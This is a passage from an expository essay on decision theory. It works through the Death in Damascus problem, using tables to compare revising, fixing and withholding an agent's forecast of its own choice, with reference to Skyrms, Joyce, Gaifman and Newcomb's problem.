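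0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

Going to Aleppo is therefore worth 9 − 8p points, and staying in Damascus is worth 1 + 8p. Damascus is better if p is above one half, and Aleppo is better if p is below one half, so whichever city the agent leans toward, the other looks better.

Brian Skyrms proposed in 1990 that we model deliberation as a series of small revisions. In a simple version, the agent calculates the value of each city, shifts its probability slightly towards the better one, and repeats the calculation with the new probability. Suppose it moves p by 0.025 for each point of difference in value. An agent that begins with a 90% probability of going to Aleppo then proceeds as follows:

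| Step | Probability of going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 1.80 | 8.20 |
| 1 | 74% | 3.08 | 6.92 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 3.85 | 6.15 |
| 3 | 58.6% | 4.31 | 5.69 |
| 4 | 55.2% | 4.59 | 5.41 |
| Limit | 50% | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Each step reduces the distance from one half by 40%. At one half, the cities have equal value and the agent has no reason to change its forecast. The forecast settles there only if the revisions are small enough. If the agent moved p by 0.125 per point, its forecast would alternate between 90% and 10% forever. The forecast would also never settle if the agent always became certain of choosing whichever city currently looked better.

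The agent's forecast of its own choice matters here only as evidence of where Death is waiting. The agent therefore only seems to break Joyce's rule when it concludes that it should stay in Damascus because it is unlikely to stay.

### Acting without a stable preference

When the forecast reaches one half, the theory no longer favours either city, so the agent may go to either and could toss a coin to decide. If Death can't foresee how the coin will land, the agent survives half the time. If he foresees coin tosses as well as he foresees choices, the agent still survives only 10% of the time. The value of 5 points for each city is therefore not a forecast of how well the agent will do.

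After picking either city, the agent must stop deliberating. Once it is certain that it is going to Aleppo, it calculates a value of 1 point for Aleppo and 9 for Damascus, so it will turn back if it reconsiders on the road. Using Gaifman's distinction between choosing and carrying out a choice, the agent can choose to follow the coin and treat the journey as part of carrying out that choice.

A deadline causes a further problem if the agent has to act on its latest comparison. In the table, the forecast approaches one half but never reaches it, so Damascus is still slightly better after any finite number of steps. An agent that starts with a 10% probability of going to Aleppo will always slightly favour Aleppo instead. The agent's initial leaning therefore decides where it goes, and Death can predict this by carrying out the same steps.

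Revising the forecast is one way to deal with a self-prediction that undermines itself. The agent could also keep the forecast fixed or withhold it. To see which of these still leads to a choice, suppose that the journey to Aleppo now costs 1 point:

| What the agent does with its forecast | Free journey | Journey costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it at 90% for Aleppo | Stays, 8.2 points to 1.8 | Stays, 8.2 points to 0.8 |
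| Revises it until it is stable | Tie at 50% for Aleppo | Tie at 43.75% for Aleppo |
| Withholds it and asks how it would fare after each act | Tie at 1 point each | Stays, 1 point to 0 |

If the agent keeps its forecast fixed, the calculation clearly favors one choice, but making that choice leaves the forecast badly wrong. The agent stays in Damascus because it thought it would probably go to Aleppo. If it could hold a probability without using it in the calculation, as Joyce's rule seems to require, it would have to choose in some other way.

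Revision avoids this mistake, but it leaves the agent with a tie even when one city costs more to reach, because the cost only changes the forecast at which the tie occurs. The agent therefore needs a rule for breaking ties that it can't get from the forecast.

An agent that assigns no probability to its own choice can still compare its chances of survival if it goes to each city. The chance is 10% for both, so it can choose by the cost of the journey. However, it can't use causal decision theory, which requires a probability for Death's location, because any such probability implies one for the agent's own act. For example, if Death is 74% likely to be in Aleppo and p is the probability that the agent goes there, then 0.1 + 0.8p = 0.74, so p is 80%. As Rabinowicz notes, the strong thesis therefore extends to every event whose probability depends on the agent's choice.

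Causal decision theorists would object that comparing chances of survival in this way treats the choice as if it could change where Death is waiting. The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, where Gaifman sides with the agent who takes one box. An agent that uses the causal theory doesn't need to predict itself there, because taking both boxes gains an extra $1,000 whatever the large box contains. In Death in Damascus, the better city depends on where Death is waiting, so the agent has to predict itself and still needs some other way to choose.
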